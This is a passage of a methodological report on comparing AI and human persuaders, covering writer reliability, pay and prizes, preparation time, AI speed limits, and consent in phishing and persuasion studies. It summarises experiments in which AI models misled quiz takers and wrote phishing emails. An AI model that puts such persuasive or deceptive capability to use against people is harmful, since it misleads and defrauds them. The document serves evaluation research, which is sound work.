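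Hackenburg and Ibrahim point out that earlier comparisons of AI and human political messages relied on non-experts from crowdsourcing platforms, whose writing can be poor. Expert writing makes for a stronger comparison group, but ten messages by one consultant still can't show what consultants in general would write. Studies should therefore report the number of writers as well as the number of messages and recipients.

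Researchers who want to measure individual writers can adapt the reliability formula to clicks. Healthcare Economist's *How do you measure whether a quality measure is reliable* gives a version for yes-or-no outcomes, in which p(1 − p) replaces σ² and p is the average success rate. With a click rate of 20% and a spread of 5 percentage points between writers, a reliability of 0.8 takes

n = 4 × (0.20 × 0.80) / 0.05² = 256

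emails per writer. They have to be 256 different emails. Sending one text to 256 people would measure the text, and a good writer might simply have had a bad day.

### From screening to a fixed pool

Researchers can sensibly start with candidates' records, which are easy to check. They can use the records to confirm that candidates do the relevant work and to exclude those with no sign of success at it, but they should rank the remaining candidates by their performance in a trial.

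Candidates then try the actual task, in the same medium and with the same kind of target, and software assigns the targets at random. The first cut should be lenient because, with σ = 20, a candidate who is truly 3 points better than average still has a 40% chance of scoring below average over three conversations. If a tournament has several rounds, researchers should add up each candidate's scores across rounds, so that a good early performance still counts and one unlucky round doesn't eliminate an able candidate.

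How strictly researchers should select recruits depends on the claim they want to make. They might keep only the top-scoring tenth for a claim about the best humans, but they should not exclude anyone by score for a claim that AI can replace human social engineers.

The remaining candidates then need a retest with new targets, and their retest scores are the ones to report as evidence of skill. If many candidates take both tests, with the same number of conversations in each, the correlation between their trial and retest scores estimates reliability. A correlation near zero means that the trial mostly measured luck or that the candidates barely differ. This check works best when some low scorers also take the retest, because high scorers alone vary less than the whole group.

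Retesting professionals is expensive. Forty people having 20 conversations each would talk for about 187 hours, which costs about £26,000 at £140 an hour. Researchers who cannot afford this can treat the contest as the retest, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with their tournament winners. The group's average will still be unbiased, because the contest uses new conversations. But the researchers will not know beforehand whether the group is skilled, and if it does poorly, they will already have paid for the contest.

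When there is a separate retest, researchers should set a standard for the whole group beforehand. For instance, they could call the recruits experts only if the group outperforms a random sample of the public by at least 2 points. They should not use the retest to drop individuals, because selecting again would again make the remaining recruits' scores too high.

Finally, the researchers should publish or register the list of persuaders before the first target meets the AI in the contest. Otherwise they could make the AI look better by excluding the strongest humans, or worse by excluding those who performed poorly. The same document should include rules for replacing anyone who drops out, since the people who leave may be the most skilled, with better-paid work elsewhere. A simple rule is to invite the next person in the trial's ranking and report the results with and without the replacements.

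## Setting pay and prizes

Persuaders who did well in a trial may still do badly in the contest if they have no reason to try. An AI system will write a full reply without a bonus, but a person paid a flat fee may send two short messages and wait for the session to end. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) object that earlier comparisons often gave human persuaders no reward for success, which may have exaggerated the AI's lead.

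Researchers use pay both to attract skilled people and to motivate them to try. The overall rate mostly determines who takes part, while effort depends on how much more a persuader earns for a good conversation than for a careless one. A fee of £140 an hour might attract an excellent fundraiser but give them no financial reason to persist with a difficult target. Few established professionals would sign up for £12 an hour plus a bonus, though those who did might work hard. A generous bonus also affects who takes part, because it appeals most to people who expect to win it.

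### Fifty bonuses of £10

Liu and colleagues recruited 1,242 people in the United States through Prolific and assigned them at random to take a quiz or persuade quiz takers. The 888 quiz takers answered ten questions with two options each, such as whether vampire bats feed on insects or blood. Of the quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader and 354 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model from Anthropic. For each question, the persuader was assigned at random to steer the quiz taker towards the right answer or the wrong one. Persuaders knew the right answer, except on questions about future events, where they saw a recent trend instead.

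Quiz takers chose the assigned answer 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% with a human, a difference of 7.6 percentage points (95% interval 4.7 to 10.6). Claude's lead was larger for wrong answers (45.7% against 35.4%) than for right ones (88.6% against 85.1%), and the gap for right answers was no longer significant when Liu and colleagues left out the easiest questions. Being misled reduced quiz takers' chances of winning bonuses for accuracy. Accuracy was 70.2% among people working alone, 62.4% when a human tried to mislead the quiz taker and 55.1% when Claude did.

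The persuaders received £5 for about half an hour's work, and the 50 most persuasive of the 354 won another £10. An extra success therefore earned a persuader nothing unless it moved them into the top 50. The bonuses averaged about £1.41 per persuader.

Luck had a large influence on who won. Each persuader met only one quiz taker, so a gullible partner could be worth more than a good argument. With an average success rate of 60%, chance alone would give scores over ten questions a standard deviation of

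√(0.60 × 0.40 / 10) ≈ 0.155, or 15.5 percentage points.

The actual figure was 19.4, so chance could account for about 64% of the variance, and differences between quiz takers presumably explain part of the rest. Luck also came from the instructions, because persuaders were not all told to argue for the right answer equally often. At the average success rates, a persuader told to do so seven times would expect about seven successes, compared with five for one told to do so three times. Unless the researchers corrected for this, some people won £10 largely because they had to lie less often.

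The prize may not have produced much effort either. Human persuaders wrote an average of 14 words per question in about two messages, the required minimum, while Claude wrote 70 words. The chat stayed open for at least two minutes, long enough to type much more, although people also had to wait for their partner's replies. But the humans' success rate did not fall over the ten questions, so there is no sign that they gave up as the quiz went on.

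The experiment is good evidence that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could outperform ordinary crowdworkers at both honest and deceptive persuasion, even when the workers had some financial reason to succeed. This makes it less likely that AI's lead in other studies came entirely from unmotivated human participants. But every human persuader was offered the same bonus terms, so the data can't show how much the bonus helped or whether a £100 bonus would have helped more.

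It is much weaker evidence about experts. Liu and colleagues did not select the persuaders for skill or experience, and anyone on the platform who joined the study could become one. A professional deceiver might have misled quiz takers far more often than 35% of the time. Knowing the subject would not have helped much, since the researchers supplied the answers.

The experiment also used an older model. It took place on 10 February 2025 with a version of Claude released in October 2024, and later models may have a larger lead. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3, another model of that period, had a success rate of 62.6%, compared with 59.3% for the earlier human persuaders on the same types of question. The difference was not statistically significant, but its 95% interval, about −0.3 to 6.7 points, is too wide to establish parity at a margin of 5 points.

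Claude's lead also shrank by about one point per question, from about 13 points on the first. Quiz takers appear to have grown suspicious after catching Claude arguing for wrong answers. If the prize had depended on 30 questions with the same partner instead of ten, the humans might have come much closer to matching Claude.

### Pay by class of persuader

Hackenburg and colleagues offered much larger rewards, on terms that differed by class of persuader. The table covers the experiments on policy. Its last column gives a rough estimate of how much more a typical persuader would have earned over the whole contest by shifting every target one percentage point further. The estimate assumes that everyone in a class is equally persuasive and that results vary by 20 points from one conversation to the next.

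| Class | Base pay per hour | Prizes | Bonus per conversation | Value of one extra point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | £12 | £10 for the top 10% | None | About 30p |
| Selected laypeople | £24 | £1,000, £750, £500 and £250 for the top four | £15 × effectiveness relative to AI; about £8 on average | About £25 |
| Elite debaters | £30 | Same four prizes | Same formula; about £8.50 on average | About £45 |
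| Elite debaters after coaching | £30 | Same four prizes | Same formula; about £10 on average | About £60 |
| Professional canvassers | £140 | Same four prizes | None | About £80 |

Under the formula, a persuader with 60% of the AI's effect earns £15 × 0.60 = £9 per conversation, and one who equals the AI earns £15. Judging by the average payments, the selected laypeople had about 53% of the AI's effect, the debaters 57%, and the coached debaters 67%. In total, debaters earned about £159 each before coaching and £267 after it.

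But the total is a poor guide to how strongly the bonus rewarded extra effort, because a debater would have earned most of it with an ordinary performance. The AI's effect was about 13 points, so each further point of human effect added about £15 / 13 ≈ £1.15 per conversation, or £21 over a debater's 18 conversations. The rest of the £45 comes from better odds of a prize, since one extra point would raise a debater's chance of finishing in the top four from 7% to almost 11%.

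For the canvassers, the same improvement would raise the chance of winning a prize from 21% to about 32%, since only 19 people were competing for four prizes. They therefore had the largest reward for improving, despite having no bonus per conversation. But £80 was only about 5% of the roughly £1,700 they earned in base pay for talking, while the debaters' £45 was about a third of theirs. It is unclear whether the sum itself matters more to people than its size compared with the money they will get anyway.

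The random laypeople had almost no financial reason to do better. They are a reasonable baseline for typical crowdworkers on typical terms, but the AI's 8.2-point lead over them is weak evidence of how well such people could do if they tried hard.

### Flat pay, prizes and pay per result

Flat pay is easy to administer and gives persuaders no financial reason to cheat to raise their scores, but only pride, interest or the hope of more work keeps them trying. Some professionals have plenty of all three, but researchers cannot easily tell which ones. Hourly pay also rewards slow conversations, while a fixed fee per conversation rewards short ones.

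Prizes based on rank let researchers advertise a large sum while knowing exactly what they will spend. They motivate people who think they are close to winning, but someone who expects a world champion to win the £1,000 may stop trying on the first day, and someone who learns halfway through that they are far behind may give up then. Keeping the rankings secret until the end reduces the second problem. Offering several smaller prizes also helps because it gives more people a realistic chance of winning.

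Prizes can also encourage gambling. If only the top four places pay, a persuader in tenth place loses nothing by trying a risky approach that usually fails. If the ranking uses simple averages, someone with three lucky conversations has a reason to stop there. Researchers can prevent stopping early by requiring everyone to complete the same number of conversations, or by pulling averages based on few conversations towards the group's average.

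Paying per result lets people with no hope of coming first still earn a reward. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform for persuasion experiments whose instructions offer human persuaders $1 for every 20 points of change in the target's belief, up to $5. The paper's analyses used AI persuaders, so they don't show whether this pay rule works.

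On that platform, the persuader argues for a claim if the target's initial agreement is 50 or below on a scale from 0 to 100, and against it otherwise. A target who starts at 50 can therefore move by at most 50 points, which is worth $2.50 at $1 per 20 points. A persuader could earn the full $5 only from a target who starts at 0 or 100, and such people may be the hardest to move. The AI's conversations also suggest that pay would depend heavily on which targets a persuader happened to get. In one analysis of 84 targets, about half moved by 4 points on average, and the others moved by about 44. A persuader would earn about 20 cents from a target in the first group and $2.20 from a target in the second.

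People whose pay depends on such differences have a strong reason to choose their targets. They may put little effort into a stubborn target, or be unpleasant so that the target leaves and is replaced. The bonus, like trial scores, should therefore count targets who leave and adjust for how much each target agreed beforehand. It should also depend on an average over many conversations. Under Hackenburg and colleagues' formula, a 20-point swing in one conversation would change a payment based on that conversation alone by about £23.

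A more direct way to cheat is to tell the target about the bonus and ask for a high rating as a favour, which would change the target's answer but not their opinion. Researchers who measure attitudes should forbid this and check the transcripts for it. In a donation contest, a plea for sympathy might be legitimate, but the rules should state whether the AI may make one too.

Pay per result also rewards lying unless the rules penalise it. In the Oxford–AISI study, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasive impact, and targets mostly could not tell which persuaders were making things up. Inventing a statistic therefore probably doesn't make a persuader less effective. In a study of fraud, that may be acceptable, because fraudsters lie. In a study of honest campaigning, researchers should deduct money for false statements or disqualify people who make them repeatedly,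 and hold the AI to the same standard.

When persuasion is measured also affects what persuaders are paid for. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their targets again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the humans' average effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero, and the AI's had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9. A bonus based on answers given immediately after a chat rewards a change that may not last. Researchers interested in lasting persuasion could hold back part of the bonus until a follow-up survey, though the delay would probably weaken its effect on effort.

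For most contests, the best mixture seems to be base pay high enough that the intended professionals will accept, a bonus for each persuader's average result, and a few modest prizes. If the budget is tight, cutting the top prize is probably better than cutting the bonus, since most people will not expect to win the prize.

### When pay and expertise change together

The Oxford–AISI study gave each class different terms, so differences between classes cannot be attributed to expertise alone. The debaters shifted attitudes by 3.6 points more than the random laypeople did, but they also earned two and a half times as much per hour, stood to gain over a hundred times as much from an extra point, and had different preparation.

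The pattern is hard to interpret. The canvassers earned by far the most per hour, yet their effect was slightly smaller than that of the selected laypeople on £24. Perhaps high pay made no difference, or perhaps the bonus per conversation motivated the laypeople more than prizes alone motivated the canvassers. The unfamiliar medium could equally have cancelled out a benefit from better pay.

Pay differences affect some of the study's comparisons less. Selected laypeople and debaters had the same prizes and bonus formula, and their base pay differed by only £6 an hour, so pay is an unlikely explanation for the debaters' 1.1-point lead. The debaters also had identical terms before and after coaching, so their higher average bonus in the later contest came from better results.

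The finding that the AI beat each class on the terms that class had still stands, but it doesn't show whether better incentives would have closed the gap. The selected laypeople's 2.5-point lead over the random ones gives a rough idea of how much pay could matter. If their other advantages did no harm, better pay contributed at most about 2.5 points, or 4.2 at the top of the 95% interval. The AI led the selected laypeople by another 5.6 points, so even if pay caused their whole lead over the random ones, they would need a further gain more than twice as large to catch up.

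A better test would vary the pay within a single pool of participants. Researchers could randomly assign half to flat pay and half to pay per result, with the same expected total, so that only the reward for success differed. Telling people their pay terms after they have agreed to take part would keep the terms from affecting who joined.

Such a test needs many conversations. If the 56 debaters had been split into two groups, and each debater had held 18 conversations, the standard error of the difference would have been about 1.3 points. The difference would have had to be at least about 3.5 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The selection tournament had 9,475 conversations and could have detected a difference of about 1.2 points. Testing whether pay matters is therefore cheaper with a large pool of laypeople, although professionals may respond to pay differently.

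### Stakes that a study cannot offer

A prize of £1,000 is small compared with what some persuaders stand to gain or lose. A salesperson may lose their job after a bad quarter, a politician may lose office, and a scammer may make a fortune or, in a compound that uses forced labour, be punished for failing. If people persuade better under such stakes than they do for a bonus, paid contests underestimate how persuasive humans can be.

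The objection is most convincing for rare, valuable conversations, such as a fraudster's final request for someone's savings, and less convincing for routine work. AppcoUK raised about £36.50 per donor for Save the Children, and only part of that could have gone to the canvasser. The outcome of any one conversation probably matters little to a canvasser who has held 10,000. An £8.50 bonus for a 14-minute chat may be as strong an incentive as many professionals have in their routine work.

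High stakes also probably have more effect over months than during a chat lasting minutes. Someone whose income depends on persuasion has a reason to study, rehearse, and discard methods that fail. They bring the resulting skill to the contest whatever the researchers pay. A larger prize during the chat, however, would not have made the debaters, who took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, type several times faster. It might have made them choose their words more carefully, or made them nervous.

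Researchers testing whether AI could replace professionals could run a field trial with live-chat sales staff. This would preserve much of the staff's usual incentive, because they would still earn commission and risk earning less in a bad month. No lawful study can reproduce a scammer's incentives in the same way, so researchers who claim that an AI outperforms criminals should report what the human persuaders stood to gain and acknowledge that those persuaders might have performed differently with more at stake.

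## Setting time, preparation and tools

Even motivated human persuaders need time to prepare and write. An AI system needs very little, so the time limits researchers choose can decide who wins. Researchers must set three budgets. Preparation time is the time before contact with the target, which persuaders may spend on research, rehearsal or coaching. Contact time is the time allowed for each message or call. Total cost covers wages and computing for the whole attempt, including setting up the AI.

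Preparation can take far longer than contact with the target. In DeleteMe's *Inside DEF CON’s Social Engineering Village*, an organiser of the DEF CON vishing contest explains that teams spend hundreds of hours over several weeks researching a company and practising with coaches, then have 22 minutes for their calls. An AI caller given the same 22 minutes would be at a large disadvantage if it had done none of the research, so equal call time alone would not make the comparison fair. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, evaluators should report both the time that human participants had and the resources they could use, such as internet access.

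### Three ways to set the budgets

| Design | What the researchers equalise | What it tests | When it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal time | Hours of preparation, minutes of contact, or both | Who does more with the same time | The situation fixes the time, or the claim is about choosing better arguments |
| Equal cost | Money spent on each side, including set-up | Who achieves more for the same money | The claim is that an employer or a criminal would switch to AI |
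| Each at its best | Nothing; each side gets whatever improves its results | Who can achieve more at all | The claim is that AI exceeds the best humans |

Giving human experts and the AI equal time works well on the phone, where both have to speak at a pace the listener can follow. But in a text chat, a limit of two minutes per message may cut a person off mid-sentence, while an AI finishes in a second.

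Researchers can also impose equal limits to find out why one side won. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) separates competence (what a human or machine knows) from performance (what it does under test conditions). For instance, an AI that beats people at a video game may react faster than any human can and see the whole map at all times. One of his remedies is to give the machine human limits and see whether its advantage shrinks. He writes mainly about image recognition, but the same method can help show whether an AI persuader wins through better arguments or faster writing.

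Comparing AI and humans at equal cost suits a claim that AI can replace human social engineers, because employers and criminals both care what they get for their money. If an AI conversation costs 50p and a human one costs £7 (14 minutes' pay at £30 an hour), the AI achieves more per pound as long as its effect is more than about 7% of the human's. Winning at equal cost is therefore weak evidence of skill, because an AI could do it while being far less persuasive than a person. The calculation also assumes that there are plenty of targets, so it doesn't apply when someone has to persuade one particular finance director.

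"Each at its best" is the hardest design to carry out, because researchers need evidence that more time would no longer help. Tests of AI on technical work show how much the time limit can matter. In *PaperBench* (2025), AI systems and human researchers tried to replicate published AI research. OpenAI's o1 led in the early hours, but the humans overtook it after 24 hours. *AutoDataBench* (2026) tested whether AI agents can write data for improving other AI systems. Kimi K3's score rose from 0.184 to 0.541 when it had 180 minutes instead of 45.

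These tasks are very different from persuasion, but they are a reason not to assume that extra time helps people but not AI. In a persuasion study, researchers could randomly assign persuaders to zero, four or 16 hours of preparation. If the four-hour and 16-hour groups do equally well, more preparation of the same kind is unlikely to help.

Researchers should record how much time and budget each side used, as well as how much it was given, because a generous allowance makes no difference if it goes unused. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), two AI agents each finished with more than half of their budget for running the AI model unspent, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline.

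### IBM's phishing test of 2023

An early contest between AI and professional social engineers had very unequal preparation. In 2023, an IBM team that writes test phishing emails competed against ChatGPT. According to IBM, the team usually takes about 16 hours to produce an email, while ChatGPT produced one in five minutes from five prompts. VentureBeat reported that 14% of recipients clicked on the human email and 11% on the AI's.

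Each email went to about 800 employees of one healthcare organisation. If the two emails went to separate groups, the 95% interval for the humans' 3-point lead runs from about −0.2 to 6.2, so the lead could be due to chance. Recipients also reported 59% of the AI's emails as suspicious, compared with 51% of the humans', and a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. But the test used only one text from each side, so it is weak evidence of how well either usually writes. Two other organisations had agreed to take part but withdrew after seeing the emails because they expected too many employees to fall for them.

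The human team had better information as well as more time. It searched public sources for details about the organisation and based its email on a real one, while ChatGPT worked from the name of the industry. IBM gives this as one reason the humans won. An AI with the same research might have done as well.

The five-minute figure also leaves out the time IBM's staff spent developing the five prompts through experiment and refinement. The staff included Stephanie Carruthers, the company's "chief people hacker", who had nearly ten years' experience of social engineering. However, a criminal who reused the prompts against a second organisation would need only the five minutes.

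Whether the humans' extra work was worthwhile depends on the number of recipients. With 800 recipients per email, the click rates imply about 112 clicks for the humans and 88 for the AI. Almost 16 extra hours of work therefore produced about 24 extra clicks, or one every 40 minutes. With 8,000 recipients per email and the same click rates, that work would have produced about 240 extra clicks, or one every four minutes.

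The click rates are out of date, because current AI systems are far more capable than the ChatGPT of 2023. The test still shows how a comparison can favour both sides at once. The humans had more time and information, while the AI's five-minute figure understated the effort it required.

### Preparation and coaching in the Oxford–AISI study

The human persuaders in the Oxford–AISI study also had very different amounts of preparation. Random laypeople had no advance notice of the policy stances, while debaters had about six weeks. Paid research time ranged from none to about 16 hours. A debater who divided 16 hours evenly among the ten stances would spend about an hour and a half on each, compared with the 15 minutes debaters have to prepare before a tournament round.

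Equal preparation is hard to define for the AI. It did not spend 16 hours reading about UK policy for the contest, but it had been trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Researchers can equalise preparation time once both sides are told the topic, but they can't equalise what each side had already learned.

After the first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether coaching would help. Of the 56 debaters, 43 attended two four-hour sessions in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them. They also reviewed transcripts of their conversations and saw what the AI would have said at key moments. When they competed again, their effect was 1.0 percentage points larger (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5), and the AI's lead over them fell from 6.0 to 4.1 points.

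These two leads, 6.0 and 4.1 points, compare debaters with the AI in the same experiment and use data from the first two experiments. The study's headline lead of 4.6 points over elite debaters comes from a different statistical model, which pools data from the first three experiments, so subtracting 4.1 from 4.6 would not give the effect of coaching.

The whole fall from 6.0 to 4.1 should not be attributed to coaching. The debaters improved by only 1.0 points, so if all these estimates come from the same calculation, the AI's effect must have been about 0.9 points smaller in the second experiment.

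The 1.0-point gain may have a cause other than coaching. The second experiment included no uncoached debaters, and those who returned had already practised on real targets in the first. The 13 who did not return may also have been less keen or less able. Coaching may still have helped, but the evidence is too imprecise to show it. Given the wide interval, the comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a gain only if the gain was about 2 points or more.

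More of the same coaching would probably not have closed the gap, because the debaters needed a further gain about four times as large as the first. The Decoder reports that in earlier research on AI persuaders, each extra factual statement was associated with an average gain of 0.3 points. At that rate, the debaters' 1.6 extra claims per conversation would correspond to about half a point. If the coaching tool displayed the AI's replies at their usual length, it also showed the debaters a method they could not type fast enough to copy.

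### An AI at human speed

Before coaching, the debaters took about 95 seconds to send a 54-word message. The AI sent 294 words in less than a second. At the debaters' pace, a message that long would take more than eight and a half minutes, and six would take 52 minutes, almost four times as long as a typical conversation in the study.

To find out how much length and speed mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues tested an AI limited to human levels of both. Its messages averaged 55 words and arrived after about 92 seconds. It was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted AI, and its estimated difference from the coached debaters was 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). The 90% interval is about −1.4 to 1.3, so the result would show parity with a margin of 2 points, but not with a margin of 1.

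An AI may write more than its instructions allow, so the researchers recalculated its target length each day with the formula

ℓ = (E − pM) / (1 − p).

Here E is the debaters' average length, p is the share of the data already collected, M is the AI's average length so far, and ℓ is the target for the AI's remaining messages. The formula follows from requiring the final average, pM + (1 − p)ℓ, to equal E. Suppose that the debaters average 51 words and that the AI has averaged 60 when half the data are in. The new target is

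ℓ = (51 − 0.5 × 60) / (1 − 0.5) = 42 words.

If the AI keeps its later messages to 42 words, they will bring its average down from 60 to 51. This matches the two sides' average message length over the whole experiment but not within each conversation, so early targets would receive longer messages from the AI than later ones. The correction also has to begin early. If the AI had still averaged 60 words with 90% of the data collected, the formula would give a length of −30 words, which is impossible.

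The restriction mainly reduced the amount of information targets received. The AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. On a 100-point scale, targets rated both the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned about 12 points lower. Their ratings for enjoyment and for feeling understood fell about half as far, and they found the restricted AI more human. After adjusting for the number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues could not distinguish the remaining difference between AI and humans from zero. They conclude that the AI's lead comes largely from how much information it delivers.

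The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though. The coached debaters made only four or five claims per conversation, fewer than half as many as the restricted AI, and still tied with it. Suppose that persuasiveness rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, at the rate implied by the AI's own fall from 37 claims to 12. The restricted AI should then have led the debaters by about

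4.2 × ln(12 / 4.6) / ln(37 / 12) ≈ 3.6 points.

That is well outside the interval for the difference. The debaters may have chosen better claims, or had another strength that made up for making fewer of them. The word limit may also have harmed the AI's writing in ways that a count of claims doesn't measure.

The restriction changed length and speed together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may give targets less chance to think of counterarguments, in which case speed could matter in itself. Researchers could separate the two by adding an AI that sends long messages slowly and another that sends short messages immediately. If the long, slow messages worked as well as the AI's usual long, fast ones, experts with plenty of prepared text might match the AI.

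### Whether speed should count

A test of whether AI can replace human experts should include its speed. A campaign that bought an AI system would have no reason to make it wait 92 seconds before each reply, so the AI's lead at full speed is the relevant result. The tie is more relevant to claims that AI understands people better than experts do or picks better arguments, and it doesn't support them.

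Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, say that fatigue belongs in the test if researchers want to know whether AI outperforms people at tiring work, and that otherwise researchers should try to remove it. Researchers should treat slow typing the same way, and decide which question they are asking before they see the results.

In the Oxford–AISI study, the humans were slow partly because the study banned them from pasting and from typing while they waited for a reply. The typing ban probably had the smaller effect. If a target took 45 seconds to reply, a persuader who could type during that time at the debaters' usual pace would add about 26 words. That would make a message of 80 words, still far shorter than the AI's 294.

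Letting persuaders paste prepared text could make a much larger difference. A persuader with a 200-word passage ready for each common objection could send almost as much text as the AI, nearly as quickly. The passages would respond less closely to what the target had just written, but experienced persuaders hear the same objections again and again.

Preparing text in advance might bring human experts level with an AI without putting them ahead. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, tested written political messages with 4,955 people. GPT-4's messages were about as persuasive as those of human persuasion experts, and more persuasive on some issues, even though the experts' typing speed didn't matter. But GPT-4 is an old system, and the readers couldn't reply.

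The ban on pasting kept out AI-written text. Researchers could also keep it out, while restricting persuaders less, by having them write passages under supervision before the chat and insert them with a click during it. If researchers allowed this in a random half of each persuader's conversations, the difference between the halves would show how much the ban had held the humans back.

The restricted AI may be a better guide than the unrestricted one to how an AI would perform on the phone. At 150 words a minute, 294 words take about two minutes to say, and few people would listen to a stranger for that long without interrupting. An AI caller would therefore lose most of its advantage in throughput. It might gain or lose in other ways, and the Oxford–AISI study included no phone calls, so this is a reason to test phone calls separately, not to assume a tie.

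### Instructions, information and AI assistance

Researchers can easily give human persuaders and an AI the same instructions, but the two may use them differently. UBC's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes a small study in which human persuaders and GPT-4 received the same general tips on persuasion. The 33 participants pretended to be considering a change such as going vegan or buying an electric car, and they found GPT-4 more persuasive. GPT-4 made more arguments and wrote more, while the humans were better at asking questions to learn about the participant.

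In the Oxford–AISI study, the AI and the human persuaders received different instructions. The AI's prompt drew on earlier research. According to The Decoder, that research found that telling AI systems to use facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than basic prompts did. For the donation experiment, the researchers chose Claude Opus 4.6, which had consistently performed best in their earlier experiments. They told it to give concrete facts about what a donation would achieve, a strategy that had worked in earlier research. The human persuaders chose their own strategies.

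A tested prompt is a form of preparation. It gives the AI the benefit of what other researchers or the AI's owner may have spent months learning. This is fair when testing whether the AI can replace human experts, because anyone who uses the AI can copy the prompt. If the comparison is meant to support a claim about skill, the humans should receive the same findings in a briefing.

It is unclear how much a briefing would help. The AI led by 6.0 points in conversations where humans relied mostly on stories, values or questions, and these conversations were no more persuasive than those where humans relied on facts. But the persuaders chose their own approach, and may have picked one that suited them or the target. Researchers could test the effect of a briefing by giving it to a random half of the persuaders.

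Information about targets raises a similar problem. Unequal personalisation might explain the tie between AI and experts in the 2024 phishing study. Giving both sides the same information removes that explanation, but the information may still help one side more. Reason's *AI Chatbots Might Already Be Better Than Humans at Debating* describes a 2025 study in which human debaters and GPT-4 sometimes received the same basic facts about their opponents, such as age, employment and political affiliation. According to press coverage quoted in Slashdot's *AI is More Persuasive Than People in Online Debates*, GPT-4 was about as persuasive as the humans when neither had these facts and more persuasive when both did.

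The small models that Czybik and colleagues used did worst with the longest profiles, so more information does not always favour AI. Researchers should therefore test humans and AI both with and without profiles. If they test only with profiles, they cannot tell whether the winner is better at persuading people or at using information about them.

Online search is harder to equalise because humans lose conversation time when they use it. Thirty seconds spent looking up a statistic is almost a third of the time debaters spent on a whole message. If the AI can search during a conversation, human persuaders should at least have time to search beforehand and access to their notes during the chat.

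The most powerful tool a human persuader could have is an AI system. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) cautions that some of its human scores may be too high because participants had access to AI tools. That is a flaw if the aim is to measure what people can do unaided. But many people now work with AI, and a comparison with unaided humans may not show what an employer would lose by replacing people who use it.

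*AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test in which AI agents build software for business users, let human participants use an AI coding assistant and gave them a soft limit of four hours per task. On most tasks, the agent scored below the better of two human attempts. A person working with an AI may therefore outperform an AI alone, at least at this kind of work.

Persuasion researchers could compare three groups on the same targets: experts alone, experts who can use AI to draft replies, and AI alone. The experts with AI are the closest match for scam workers who already write their messages with ChatGPT. They are also the relevant group for a charity deciding whether to replace its fundraisers with an AI system, since it could give the fundraisers the system instead.

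## Getting consent and keeping the contest clean

A persuasion contest measures what the persuader gets another participant to believe or do, so it can harm that person in a way that comparing AI with radiologists on old scans can't harm a patient. Consent normally depends on telling people what will happen to them, but someone who expects a deceptive message will read it differently. Recruiting better experts increases the risk to targets, because a skilled manipulator competing for a cash prize can do more damage than a crowdworker.

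### What the targets knew

Researchers and contest organisers have dealt with this in very different ways.

| Study or contest | Who gave permission | What targets knew beforehand | Likely effect on the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* | A university ethics board and the recruits | That they would receive targeted marketing emails | More trust in a tailored email |
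| Czybik and colleagues | The university's administration, its elected staff council and two data protection offices | That phishing training was coming, but not exactly when | Fewer clicks on all the emails |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Two review bodies and the targets | That they were in a study, but not whether their partner was human | Only people willing to chat for pay took part |
| DEF CON vishing contest | Its organisers; neither the companies nor their staff agreed | Nothing | Natural reactions, but to a limited range of methods |

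In the first of these studies, the sign-up form described the project in detail but did not mention phishing or the tracking of clicks. The researchers judged this deception necessary because the truth would have made people suspicious. Afterwards they fully debriefed everyone and advised them on how to resist phishing and clean up their personal information online. Each recruit also received a $5 gift card or had $5 donated to charity.

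The cover story probably affected the clicks. Someone expecting a targeted marketing email has a reason to open and trust one. The university employees in the study by Czybik and colleagues had instructions to delete anything suspicious without clicking, even if they thought the email was part of the exercise. Czybik and colleagues cite an experiment in which unwarned people clicked more often. Human-written emails did better in the first study, but the recipients' expectations differed too much to tell from this which writer was more skilled.

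The employees did not give individual consent and could not withdraw, because the training was mandatory. Neither the university nor the researchers' institute had an ethics board. Czybik and colleagues cite the Menlo Report, a guide to ethics in computer security research, to justify the arrangement, and argue that the extra risk was small because generic phishing emails would have gone out anyway. That argument is convincing for the generic emails but less so for the personalised ones, since ordinary training would not have involved searching the web for thousands of employees and writing a profile of each. The researchers limited the risk by keeping the profiles on their own servers, deleting them afterwards, and never linking clicks to individuals.

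They also read every email before sending it and removed four. Such a review could bias a contest if it removed one side's most effective messages, but here the AI's click rate would have risen by only about 0.1 percentage points even if all four had drawn clicks.

The DEF CON organisers don't debrief anyone. They told McKay that they keep silent to protect the employees who answered the phone. That concern is reasonable, since a company might discipline a receptionist who gave away too much, but it is a stronger reason to withhold the receptionist's name from the employer than to skip the debriefing.

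Open consent, as in the Oxford–AISI study, avoids most of these difficulties, although people who would never sign up for such a chat may be harder or easier to persuade. The AI's lead held in targets' first sessions and was statistically significant in 45 of 49 subgroups. These results suggest that the lead holds across different kinds of volunteers, but they don't show how people who refuse would respond.

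Consenting targets still need a debriefing if a persuader may have told them something false. Targets in the Oxford–AISI study mostly failed to notice inaccurate claims, so people are unlikely to correct the resulting false beliefs on their own. But correcting those beliefs right after the chat would interfere with a follow-up survey months later. Researchers who want to measure lasting effects could forbid false claims, or choose topics on which a temporary false belief does no harm.

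### Rules that limit both sides

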